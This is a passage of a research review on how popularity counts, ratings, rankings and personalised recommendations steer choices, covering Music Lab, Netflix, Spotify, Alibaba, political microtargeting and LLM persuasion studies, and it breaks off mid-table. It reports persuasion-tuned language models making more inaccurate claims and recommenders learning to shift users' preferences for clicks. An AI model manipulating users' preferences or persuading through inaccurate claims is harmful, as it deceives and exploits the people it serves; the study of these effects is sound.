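The site randomly assigned visitors to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of bands and songs. Visitors in each world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so if people ignored the counts, each song would end up about equally popular in all eight, apart from chance differences in who arrived. To estimate the size of these chance differences, the researchers repeatedly split the independent group in two at random and compared the halves. If the worlds differ more than the halves do, the excess must come from the counts.

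They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid with positions shuffled for each visitor, so only the download counts could spread influence. In the second, visitors in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. The table uses figures from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), which reanalysed the data. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally downloads are divided among songs. It is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if a single song takes nearly all of them.

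| | Gini, independent group | Gini, worlds with counts | Average gap in a song's share, independent group | Average gap in a song's share, between worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, shuffled positions | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Column, ordered by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%. A typical song's share therefore differed between two ranked worlds by more than half that average, though the songs and the kind of visitor were the same. Quality still had some effect, since the songs that did best in the independent group rarely flopped and the worst rarely became hits, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any result was possible for the rest.

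Showing counts alone raised the Gini coefficient by 0.10, while showing counts in a ranked column raised it by 0.31. Rank may account for most of the difference, but the second version also replaced a grid with a long column, which takes more scrolling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

Krumme and colleagues split a visitor's behaviour into two steps, choosing a song to play and then deciding whether to download it. In their model, the chance of playing song *i* is proportional to

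V × (αA + D)

where *V* reflects its position on the screen, *A* the appeal of its title (its share of plays in the independent group) and *D* its downloads so far. The number α sets how long titles continue to matter. Since the appeal scores are shares of a whole, α is roughly the total number of downloads at which the crowd begins to outweigh the titles. The best fit was about 900 for the grid and 200 for the column, in worlds that ended with about 1,000 downloads. In the column, then, the crowd took over early, while in the grid it only did so near the end.

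The second step in the model depends only on the song's quality, so counts affect which songs people play but not whether they like them enough to download them. A simulation of this model gives a Gini of 0.52 for the ranked version, against 0.51 in the real data. This is decent evidence that the results can be explained without an effect on downloading, but it doesn't prove there was none. Krumme and colleagues also point out that a title's appeal had almost no correlation with the song's download rate once played, but they measured this in the independent group, which saw no counts.

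The counts at Music Lab were true. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested false counts on 12,207 people by inverting the chart, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. However, the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded less overall when the chart was inverted. An operator could therefore steer people towards weak songs without information about any user, but total use of the site would fall somewhat.

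*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, by the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt, offers a plausible explanation for the recovery. If enough people resist the false signal and choose what is best, their choices enter the count and weaken the signal for later users. An operator that keeps replacing the true count with a false one would prevent this correction.

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on a working website in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave some of more than 100,000 comments a single positive or negative vote as soon as they appeared. The positive vote led to more positive votes later. The negative vote led to more negative votes, but also to enough positive ones to cancel them out. False popularity and false unpopularity may therefore not influence later votes equally.

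### Displayed ratings

Displayed ratings can influence people through anchoring. In research from the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people who see a number before making an estimate tend to start from that number and adjust too little, even if the number is arbitrary. If a film site shows a user a predicted rating of four stars before she rates the film, the prediction can act as an anchor.

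Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, tested whether displayed predictions influence users' ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers. Users re-rated films while seeing predicted ratings, some of which the team had raised or lowered by one star. The new ratings moved towards the displayed predictions. This changed the opinions users stated, but may not have changed their tastes or choices.

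Adomavicius and colleagues came closer to actual choices by asking people how much they would pay for songs. The site displayed randomly generated star ratings, and people offered more for songs with higher ratings. In a second study, the researchers added errors to a real system's recommendations and found a similar effect. The random ratings were not based on the participants, but participants could reasonably take a recommendation as a prediction of their own taste. Part of the effect may therefore be due to claimed personalisation, which would not apply to an ordinary average of other people's ratings.

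An anchor can also influence choices without a rating. In *Investigating Mere-Presence Effects of Recommendations on the Consumer Choice Process*, Köcher, Jannach and colleagues (2016) built two fictitious online shops, one with 18 backpacks and one with 24 hotels. Half the participants saw one randomly chosen item marked as a recommendation.

In the backpack shop, 6.7% of participants chose the recommended item, compared with 5.6% expected from random choice. In the hotel shop, 3.8% did, compared with 4.2%. The experiments had 164 and 239 participants, and only half of them saw a recommendation, so a fairly large effect could easily have been missed. The backpack data are compatible even with the recommendation doubling the item's chance of being chosen.

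The recommendation did affect what kind of item people chose. For every extra kilogram the recommended backpack weighed, the chosen one weighed about 260 grams more, and for every extra euro the recommended hotel cost, the chosen one cost about 20 cents more. People who saw a light backpack recommended chose one weighing 2.26 kg on average, while those who saw a heavy one chose one weighing 2.60 kg, or 15% more (the paper gives 13%). The recommended hotel's star category had no such effect, perhaps because people had already decided which category they wanted.

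So a booking site might get people to choose pricier hotels by recommending a very expensive one that hardly anybody books. If a test counted only bookings of the recommended hotel, the recommendation would appear to have failed. But the participants in this study were mostly students who weren't spending any money, and it isn't clear how much an anchor would influence people who were.

### Ten songs and plenty of time

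*Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2018) reports an experiment in which popularity and ratings seemed to have no effect. The researchers had 1,107 people, almost all university students, listen in computer rooms to ten songs from the American charts of 1968. Few of them knew the songs. Each participant had a budget of €1.98, enough to buy two songs at their real price of €0.99, and the researchers sent them the songs they bought.

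A control group saw the songs in a two-row grid with shuffled positions. Three other groups saw the same grid with either star ratings, download counts, or a recommendation for a second song after the first purchase. The stars and counts were based on the control group's purchases. The recommendation was minimally personalised, as it was the song most often bought by control participants who had also bought the first one. A fifth group saw a scrollable vertical list, sorted by the control group's downloads, that showed three songs at a time.

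Neither the stars, the counts nor the recommendation significantly changed any song's share of downloads. Antenore and colleagues describe the influence as essentially zero, which is stronger than their test can support. They tested each of the ten songs separately and required a p-value below .005 to correct for the multiple comparisons. With only about 280 to 390 downloads in each of these conditions, a song with a 10% share would have had to gain or lose roughly 6 or 7 percentage points to reach significance. The results are evidence against a large effect on any one song, but the test could have missed a moderate effect or a slight shift towards all the popular songs at once.

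With the vertical list, people played the songs near the top more, and plays became significantly more unequally distributed. According to the paper's abstract, market inequality appeared once exploration became slightly more cumbersome, but this is true only of plays. Inequality in downloads did not change significantly, though the top two songs together accounted for 45% of downloads.

Antenore and colleagues conclude that mental shortcuts, rather than social influence, distort markets. Their list can't establish that, because it required scrolling, put popular songs first, and drew on earlier participants' download counts, all at the same time. A scrolling list in random order would have isolated the effect of the effort of scrolling, and a sorted grid would have isolated the effect of rank.

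Position had some effect even in the easy layout. The top left slot, which held a randomly chosen song, got 1.5% to 4% more plays than other slots and up to 5% more downloads. This doesn't fully match the Expedia result. Participants played an average of 13 songs, including repeats, from a catalogue of ten, and every song got nearly the same share of plays, so most people must have heard most of the songs. Yet the first slot still got more downloads. People may judge the other songs against the first one they hear. The 5% figure is the largest from several comparisons, so the usual advantage was probably smaller.

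### What determines the size of the effect?

The difference between the two music experiments' results probably has a lot to do with how much effort it took to hear every song. Each ranked world at Music Lab had roughly 700 visitors and 2,500 plays, so the average visitor tried only three or four of the 48 songs, and rank could influence which ones. In the ten-song experiment, held in computer rooms, people could hear every song before deciding, and they spent an average of nearly 17 minutes on it. Expedia's customers also tended to look at few options, as only 7% of the searches in the data had more than one click. Most real catalogues are far larger than 48 songs, so the ten-song experiment is the less typical case.

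Prior knowledge should also reduce influence, since someone who already knows what she wants has less use for a hint, but the evidence for this is mixed. The smaller shift among Indian voters is consistent with it, though those voters differed from the American participants in many other ways. Köcher and colleagues measured how much their participants knew about backpacks or hotels and found no sign that anchors worked less well on experts. Nearly all the students in the ten-song experiment were unfamiliar with the songs, yet the ratings didn't noticeably sway them, apparently because they could quickly judge the songs for themselves.

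Antenore and colleagues suggest that money made their participants choose more carefully. But the money came from the researchers, and every group had the same budget, so the experiment can't show how the money affected their choices. They propose repeating it with free songs. The Expedia data suggest that high stakes don't protect people from the effects of rank, because those customers were spending their own money on rooms averaging $160 a night. Even customers who carefully compare the hotels they see can miss others lower in the list.

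Adomavicius and colleagues found in earlier experiments that a displayed rating had less effect when people thought the system was unreliable, which suggests that anchoring on ratings is not purely automatic. Cosley and colleagues found that users could tell when a system was manipulating its predicted ratings. A site that inflates ratings may therefore influence users at first but lose that influence as they notice the manipulation.

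Distrusting a ranking reduces its influence only if people change what they read. When Epstein and colleagues placed an alert about bias on their mock search engine, the shift in voting preferences fell from 39.0% to 22.1%. A more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8%. People who saw the alerts spent more time on lower-ranked results. To eliminate the effect, the researchers had to change the order of the results, alternating pages that favoured one candidate with pages that favoured the other.

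## How much does knowing the user add?

Ranks and download counts can influence people even when every visitor sees the same ones. Measuring what a profile adds requires comparing a personalised recommender with one that treats all users alike. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Netflix, using viewing records and a mathematical model to estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose if it replaced its current system with a simpler one. Five of the six authors worked at Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

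### A model of what people watch

Netflix recommends crime dramas mostly to people who like them, so the model has to separate the effect of taste from that of the recommendation. Each day, every user picks one title or watches nothing. The value of title *j* to user *i* on day *t* is

u(i, j, t) = A(i, t) · B(j) + bonus(j, position) + chance

*B* is a list of numbers describing the title, which the model infers from who watches it, not from labels such as genre. *A* is an equally long list of how much the user likes each of those features, based on what she has watched so far. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives a high number when the title suits her. The bonus is what the title gains from appearing on her home page, and it depends on whether the title is in the large banner, among the top 25 or among the top 100. A recommendation might work by making people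 aware of a title or by suggesting that they will like it, and the bonus covers both.

If *v* is the value without the chance term, the probability that the user picks title *j* is

exp(v(j)) / (1 + sum of exp(v(k)) over all titles k)

where the 1 stands for watching nothing.

The bonus for a given title and position is the same for all users, but its effect on their behaviour varies. Suppose a bonus triples the odds of watching a film. Someone with a 0.1% chance of watching it goes to 0.3%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. Someone with a 5% chance goes to 13.6%, a gain of 8.6 points. Both people are equally suggestible in this model, and their gains differ only because the second was already more likely to watch the film.

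To estimate the bonuses, Zielnicki and colleagues relied on Netflix's practice of varying its recommendations partly at random to learn from the results. Two people with the same history can therefore see different titles. The researchers assumed that, among users who look the same to the recommender, any differences in what they see are unrelated to their tastes. They fitted the model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users, choosing from some 7,000 titles.

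They then checked the model against a randomised experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed each of eight groups of about a million users more titles from one category (such as films) and fewer from outside it. The researchers used this to measure diversion ratios, the share of views lost by the less prominent titles that goes to a particular other title. If the less prominent titles lose 100 views and a film gains 8 of them, the diversion ratio to that film is 0.08. The model, fitted only to the control group, predicted these ratios fairly well. The correlation between predicted and measured ratios was 0.86, and the model explained 73% of their variation.

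This is good evidence that the model can predict the effect of modest changes. But the changes in the experiment were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, and every group saw a home page with some personalisation. So the estimates of what Netflix would lose by abandoning personalisation extrapolate well beyond what the experiment tested.

### What Netflix would lose

Zielnicki and colleagues simulated three replacements for the current system. The first fills the page with random titles, the second shows everyone the most-watched titles, and the third uses matrix factorisation, a standard personalisation method that Netflix was using about ten years earlier. Matrix factorisation starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each title. Most cells are empty because most people have seen few of the titles. The method finds a short list of numbers for each user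 and each title, so that combining a user's list with a title's list roughly reproduces the filled cells. Combining the lists in the same way predicts the empty cells.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches something on a given day, including titles she finds by searching. Concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, which rises when fewer titles account for most of the viewing.

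Even with random recommendations, Netflix would keep 84% of its engagement. People could still search, and the simulation did not change the "continue watching" row. Showing everyone the most popular titles would recover 4 of the 16 lost percentage points without predicting anyone's taste. Matrix factorisation, a fairly old and simple form of personalisation, would recover another 8, and the current system the last 4. Matrix factorisation therefore provides two-thirds of what personalisation adds over popularity. Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version, so a well-tuned one might do better.

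The 12% loss may be larger than the gain from profiling, because the most popular titles don't necessarily make the best single page for everyone. Several of them may appeal to the same viewers, so a page that mixed a hit thriller with a children's film and a Korean drama might get more people to watch something.

The loss could also be larger, because the model gives recommendations the same bonus under any system. Zielnicki and colleagues point out that people would probably trust Netflix's suggestions less if they got worse. The simulated popularity page isn't entirely free of personal data either, because it leaves out titles the user has already watched.

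### Three times the chance, 6.8% of the gap

The same study estimated how much recommendations do for individual titles. Recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that she watches it. Yet this effect accounts for only 6.8% of the gap between users who get a recommendation for a title because Netflix expects them to like it and average users who don't get one. The researchers divide the gap into three parts:

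- Selection (51.3%) is the difference that would exist without any recommendation, because Netflix picks people who are more likely to watch the title anyway.
- Exposure (6.8%) is what the recommendation would add for an average user.
- Targeting (41.9%) is how much more the recommendation adds for the people Netflix picks than for an average user.

Exposure can triple the chance of viewing and still be a small part of the gap because an average user has a tiny chance of watching any particular title on a given day. If we call that chance 1 unit, the published shares imply roughly the following:

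| | Without the recommendation | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| User whom Netflix picks | 16 | 30 | 14 |

If an average user's chance of watching a title without a recommendation is set at 1, the chance for users Netflix picks to receive the recommendation is about 30. Of the 29-point difference, 15 points are selection, because these users were already more likely to watch the title. Another 2 points are the effect of exposure on an average user, and the remaining 12 are the extra effect of targeting the recommendation at these users. A recommendation roughly triples an average user's chance of viewing, from 1 to 3. It less than doubles the chance for the users Netflix picks, from 16 to 30, but adds far more views because they start from a higher level. These numbers are approximate, since the tripling and the shares are averages over many titles.

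Zielnicki and colleagues write that targeting is "7 times larger" than exposure, but their shares, 41.9% for targeting and 6.8% for exposure, give a ratio of about 6.2. The number 7 better fits a comparison of the recommendation's total effect on the people Netflix picks (exposure plus targeting, or 48.7% of the gap) with its effect on an average user, which gives a ratio of 7.2.

The paper also adds selection and targeting together, attributing 93% of the gap to the system's ability to identify the right users. This correctly describes the gap, but it includes selection, which isn't influence because those people would have watched more anyway. Without selection, the remaining 48.7% of the gap is the recommendation's effect on the people Netflix picks, and 86% of that effect depends on having picked them well.

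Targeting helped moderately popular titles most. The biggest hits appeal to so many people that it matters less who sees them, and the researchers suggest that the smallest titles may be too niche to target effectively. Selection, exposure and targeting were about equally important under matrix factorisation, so the dominance of targeting is specific to Netflix's current system rather than true of personalisation in general.

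### Podcasts

The Netflix figures for whole systems come from a simulation, but Spotify has compared two kinds of recommendation in an experiment. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses that experiment, which covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, all of them saw a shelf of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home page. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

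Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%. Since the control group averaged 0.077 streams per person, this amounts to about 22 extra streams per 1,000 users. The increase came from people who otherwise wouldn't have listened to a podcast. The researchers estimate that those who would have listened to one anyway streamed slightly fewer.

The control group's suggestions also relied on some profiling, so the experiment measures what a music history adds to a rough demographic profile. A comparison with one list for everybody would probably have shown a larger gain, though it's hard to say how much larger.

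The effect shrank quickly after the two weeks ended. This is some evidence that personalised suggestions didn't create a lasting appetite for podcasts, but it isn't a clean test, because Spotify first removed the shelf for both groups and then gave everyone the personalised version in a less prominent position in late May.

### Shopping without personal data

The largest losses from removing personal data were at Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports a one-day experiment on 555,800 customers in the summer of 2019. The home page stopped using personal data for a random subset of them, so the algorithm could only recommend products by general popularity.

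Customers clicked on 1.1% of recommended products, down from 4.5%, and sales through the recommendations fell by 81%. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun now teaches, the number of different products on the home page dropped from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 took up 90% of the space. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales through the recommendations, while leading sellers lost 79%.

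The 81% figure leaves out what customers did next. Using the same experiment, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* that many customers turned to the search bar, which worked as usual. Sales through recommendations fell by 1.106 per customer (the paper gives no currency), but sales through search rose by 0.584, offsetting 52.8% of the loss.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the loss across both channels. Search sales rose 6.4%, so the control group must have spent about 9.1 per customer through search, compared with 1.363 through recommendations. The net loss of 0.522 is therefore about 5% of the combined total. Removing personal data eliminated most sales through the home page, but customers spent far more through search, where they could still find what they wanted.

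### Why the losses differ

The three studies define their percentages differently. Netflix's 12% is a loss relative to the personalised system, while Spotify's 28.9% is a gain relative to the less personalised one. Measured the same way as Netflix's, Spotify's figure is a loss of 22% (from 128.9 to 100). The table uses the same baseline for all three.

| | Alternative to the personalised version | Loss through the home page | Loss including other routes |
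|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix (simulated) | Most popular titles | Not published | 12% of engagement |
| Spotify | Most popular podcasts for the user's age, gender and country | 36% of podcast streams | 22% of podcast streams |
| Alibaba | Generally popular products | 81% of sales | About 5% of sales |

The losses through the home page depend partly on how much people's tastes overlap. Netflix has about 7,000 titles, and a good thriller can appeal to a large share of its users. Alibaba has about two billion listings, and even a very popular dress won't interest most shoppers on a given day. Without personal data, Alibaba's algorithm showed clothes 91% less often, but groceries and furniture over four times as often. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because nearly everybody buys groceries and furniture, so the algorithm can recommend them without knowing who is looking.

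Losses across the whole service also depend on how easily people can find things for themselves. Alibaba's customers could search for what they wanted, but Spotify's users had never tried a podcast there, so many of them wouldn't have known what to search for. Experience with the site seems to help as well. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary from USC Marshall, Sun's previous university, reports that the losses at Alibaba were greatest among customers who were newer to the site, female or from smaller cities.

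The loss from removing personal data also depends on what replaces it. Alibaba removed the data for one day from a system designed to use it. A company facing a permanent ban would redesign its home page, perhaps by asking visitors what they were looking for, and would probably lose less. Yuan and colleagues note that in a 2019 review of published tests, personalised systems usually beat popularity-based ones by single-digit percentages, which makes Alibaba's 81% an extreme case.

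### Finding what people want and steering them

All these experiments measure how well a system finds things that people will watch, hear or buy. Steering is a different task, because the operator has already decided what it wants people to choose. Netflix can recommend a thriller to one user and a cartoon to another, and count both as successes. An operator that wants everyone to watch the same documentary, or vote for the same candidate, can't choose a different item for each user, which is what made personalisation so valuable in these studies.

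In the Netflix model, an operator promoting one title gains nothing from profiling if it has room to show the title to everyone, because a recommendation raises every user's chance of watching. A profile becomes useful when space is limited, because recommending the title to a user Netflix would have picked for it produces about seven times as many extra views as recommending it to an average user. But the title already suits those users, and the operator will eventually run out of them. Knowing that the remaining users dislike documentaries, for example, doesn't make them easier to persuade.

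The Alibaba experiment accidentally showed that recommendations can influence people without a profile of them. The popularity-based home page was much worse at selling products directly, but it still changed what people looked for. When groceries and furniture filled the page, customers looked at 26% more of these products in search results, compared with a 7% increase for search as a whole. They also used more generic search terms, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the recommendations had given them new ideas about what to buy.

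### Tailoring the message

An operator with a fixed goal can still use a profile to decide how to argue for it. A campaign for a new immigration law might stress economic growth to one voter and family ties to another. Several experiments have tested whether such tailoring makes political messages more persuasive, and most have found that it adds little.

The best case for tailoring comes from *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023). They first tested a set of political adverts on a large sample to learn which worked best on which kinds of people. They then showed new participants the advert predicted to work best on people like them, the advert that had worked best overall, or one picked at random. Comparing the first two groups comes very close to measuring the gain from profiling.

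When all the adverts argued for the same policy, tailoring outperformed the alternatives by 70% or more on average. If the true advantage over the best single advert was 70%, showing everyone that advert would achieve about 59% of the effect of tailoring. The advantage was mostly confined to one of the two policies tested, and it was smaller in a second study, in which the system chose which policy to advertise to each person.

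Choosing adverts by one characteristic, such as ideology, worked as well as combining it with others, such as age and moral values. This is why co-author David Rand told MIT Sloan that "we didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", even though targeting by a single trait was effective. Each extra characteristic divides the sample into smaller groups, which makes it harder to tell which advert works best in each. A more detailed profile therefore helps only if its benefit outweighs the additional errors.

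Large language models can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a fixed set. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on four issues, tailored to each participant's demographic and political details. In an experiment with 8,587 people, tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average and untailored ones by 6.20. The difference was not significant (p = .226), so it isn't good evidence that tailoring backfired. But the p-value implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so tailoring is unlikely to have added more than about 1 point.

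Argyle et al. (2025) found something similar when they compared generic messages from a language model with tailored ones and with messages that got people to think about the issue through interaction. Neither alternative was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models talk to about 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Personalisation increased the models' persuasive effect by less than 1 percentage point on average, even though conversation might give a model more opportunity to use what it knows about a user. Training models specifically to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most effective methods worked largely by getting the models to make more factual claims, many of them less accurate,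 and these methods can be used on anyone.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate an assigned topic online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the debates in which the two were not equally persuasive.

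This figure compares GPT-4 with humans, so it combines the effect of personal information with that of arguing against a machine. Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more or less persuasive than human opponents. That suggests the information helped, but, like Agudo and Matute's main argument, it doesn't directly test the difference between the two conditions. Each condition also had far fewer participants than in the *Science* experiments. The study therefore doesn't show that a few demographic details can make an otherwise ordinary persuader more persuasive than humans.

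### Why tailoring helps products more than arguments

The best film or piece of clothing differs from person to person, but the best argument seems to vary less. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock found across many survey experiments that the same political message tends to shift different groups' views in the same direction and by similar amounts. If the strongest argument for a policy is the strongest for nearly everyone, a campaign can find it by testing and then show it to all voters.

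The experiments with language models may underestimate what profiling could do. They mostly gave the model a short list of traits and had it predict what would persuade someone with those traits. Its predictions could be poor even if people differed in which arguments worked on them. Tappin and colleagues instead learned from measured responses and found a larger benefit, at least on one issue. Field tests of adverts matched to personality have also reported gains, but these are hard to interpret because advertising platforms' own algorithms determine who sees each advert.

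A large platform could test thousands of messages on millions of people and use their long histories to predict who responds to what. With that much data, it might find useful differences between people that are too small to detect in a survey of a few thousand. These message experiments show that a handful of personal details adds little to a good argument, but none of them had access to such histories, so they can't set an upper limit on what a platform could achieve.

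## Must an algorithm model a person to steer choices or change what that person wants?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose which opinions to promote, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* that a recommender can learn to change what people want even if nobody intends it to. His argument prompted a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. In the post that started it, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) quoted the key passage and asked whether anyone had evidence for it.

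### Russell's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A social media company trains its algorithm to get as many clicks as possible.
2. If a user is easy to predict, the algorithm can show her items that she will probably click on.
3. The items she sees can change her preferences in ways that make her easier to predict.
4. The algorithm can therefore get more clicks by changing her preferences than by serving the ones she already has.
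5. Training favours whatever gets the most clicks, so the algorithm learns to change her preferences.

Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists "the resurgence of fascism" among the consequences.

Changes that make users more predictable help the platform only if they also make people click more, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worthless to the platform. The last step of the argument is the most doubtful, because training may never find the best available strategy.

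zdgroff agreed that this could happen in principle but doubted that it was already happening. Changing people is hard, so any gain from doing so would probably be lost in noise, and it would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

By a rough estimate, the gain could be large enough to matter. Suppose users click on 5% of the items they see, and watching one particular video raises this to 5.1% for the next 100 items. That adds 0.1 clicks per person, ten times the gain from showing one item with a 6% chance of a click instead of one with a 5% chance. If clicks are independent, a test would need about 3,800 people in each group for this difference to be twice its standard error. A large platform could easily run such a test, so the main uncertainty is whether videos have such lasting effects.

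zdgroff also distinguished changing preferences from providing information, such as introducing someone to a new YouTube channel. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, thought the line between the two was thin, and asked which of them explains why groups disagree about abortion.

### A simpler explanation

A commenter called reallyeli offered a rival explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. Seeing it makes them more radical, and they then click on even more of it.

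This explanation requires only that extreme content gets clicks now and that exposure to it changes people. Russell's explanation also requires that the training process credits a recommendation with later clicks, and that the algorithm detects the connection. Neither explanation requires a detailed profile. An algorithm could learn from averages that a certain kind of video makes people click more in future, and then show it to everybody.

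SamClarke pointed out that it may not matter whether the algorithm radicalises people "intentionally", because training can favour a model that changes preferences even if the model has no goals. In reply, reallyeli suggested asking instead whether training would still produce an algorithm that showed as much extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, in which case the algorithm's effect on preferences doesn't explain why it shows extreme content.

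The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If Russell is right, a company could remove the incentive by training its algorithm only on immediate clicks, but if reallyeli is right, such an algorithm would radicalise people just as before.

### Myopic and long-run systems

A recommender's objective can be written as

c(0) + δc(1) + δ²c(2) + …

where *c(k)* is the chance of a click *k* items from now, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later clicks count. A myopic system has δ = 0, so it considers only the next click. Systems that rank each item by predicted engagement with that item are myopic in this sense. Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error on rewards, can use a higher δ and so take later clicks into account. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, described the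 use of RL for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

Suppose an app can show a user calm clips or angry ones. She always has a 50% chance of clicking on a calm clip. She has a 40% chance of clicking on the first angry clip, but seeing it changes her, and she then has a 70% chance of clicking on each later angry clip.

| | First clip | Each later clip | Expected clicks on ten clips |
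|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| Angry | 40% | 70% | 6.7 |

A myopic system that has these numbers shows her calm clips, but a long-run system shows her angry ones if δ is above one third. The long-run system gives up a few clicks now because changing what she wants brings more later, as Russell describes.

If the first angry clip had a 55% chance of a click, both systems would show angry clips from the start and she would change in the same way under either, so her feed couldn't show which explanation was correct. To tell the explanations apart, reallyeli suggested offering an algorithm two items, one that gets more clicks now and one that gets fewer but polarises the people who click on it. If the algorithm chose the polarising item, that would be evidence for Russell's explanation.

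A myopic system can also accidentally change what a user wants. Most recommenders occasionally try something new to learn what a user likes. If the system in the table tries one angry clip, the user changes, and angry clips then do better than calm ones in further trials, so the system keeps showing angry clips.

### One user and four counters

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, studied this kind of accident mathematically. Their model has one user, whose opinion on some issue lies between −1 and +1. A news site shows her one article at a time, and every article takes one of the two extreme positions, −1 or +1. After each article, her opinion becomes

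α × initial opinion + β × current opinion + γ × position of the article

where the three weights add up to 1. Her chance of clicking on the article is

½ + ½ × current opinion × position of the article

so she clicks more often on articles that agree with her, and most often when her opinion is extreme.

The recommender counts how often it has shown each of the two positions and how often she has clicked on each. It shows the position with the higher click rate 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. These counts are a very simple user model. The system has no representation of her opinion or of how articles affect it, and it optimizes only for the next click.

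In one example, α and γ are 0.15, β is 0.70, and the user starts with a mildly positive opinion of 0.3. If the site showed her both positions equally often, her opinion would settle at an average of 0.15. With the recommender, it settles at 0.6 if the recommender comes to favor positive articles and at −0.3 if it comes to favor negative ones. Early luck can determine which happens, much as it determined which songs became hits at Music Lab.

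The click rate rises from 50% with a random feed to 77% with a feed that favors positive articles. If the user's opinion had stayed at 0.3, the click rate with the same feed would have been 63.5%. Half of the 27-point increase therefore comes from matching articles to her initial opinion, and half from the change in her opinion.

An operator that wanted to push opinion towards +1 would gain nothing from using the counts to profile users. It could show positive articles every time, and this user's opinion would settle at 0.65, slightly higher than with the personalised feed. Every other user's opinion would also settle 0.5 higher than with a balanced feed, because articles have the same effect on everyone in this model. Using the counts helps the site get clicks, but it may push half of the users away from +1.

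The change in opinion isn't a lasting preference shift either. If the site went back to showing both positions equally often, the expected gap between the user's opinion and 0.15 would shrink by 30% with each article, leaving about 3% of it after ten articles.

Several assumptions help produce the result. The site has no moderate articles, so each one pulls the user towards an extreme, and she changes her mind after seeing a headline even if she doesn't click. Rossi and colleagues call the assumption about headlines conservative because a user influenced only by articles she chose to read would mostly absorb those she agreed with, which would bias her opinion further.

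Later models that changed these assumptions produced milder results. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) examines a whole population and finds that a recommender can strongly affect individuals while leaving the distribution of opinions unchanged. If some people move left while as many others move right, a survey that samples different people each year would show no overall change.

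*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates users who can like, dislike or ignore videos. Populations with mostly neutral opinions were easier to polarise, while already polarised populations did not become more so. Promoting viral videos, chosen by their popularity with all users, could reduce polarisation. Davidson and Ye also describe a 2019 model by Perra and Rocha in which all but one of the methods for personalising a feed failed to shift an evenly divided population, but opinions moved quickly when the system pushed one position into people's feeds.

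### What happens when the system plans ahead

Carroll and colleagues compared myopic and long-run recommenders on the same simulated users. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, and a user valued an item more the closer its direction was to hers. All the users' preferences started near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were around 80 degrees, and much less randomly around 270, so a recommender could get more engagement from them in those two regions.

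The researchers scored each system's recommendations using three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They called the last set "natural" preferences, treating random recommendations as an approximation of having no recommender.

| System | Scored by current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
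|---|---|---|---|
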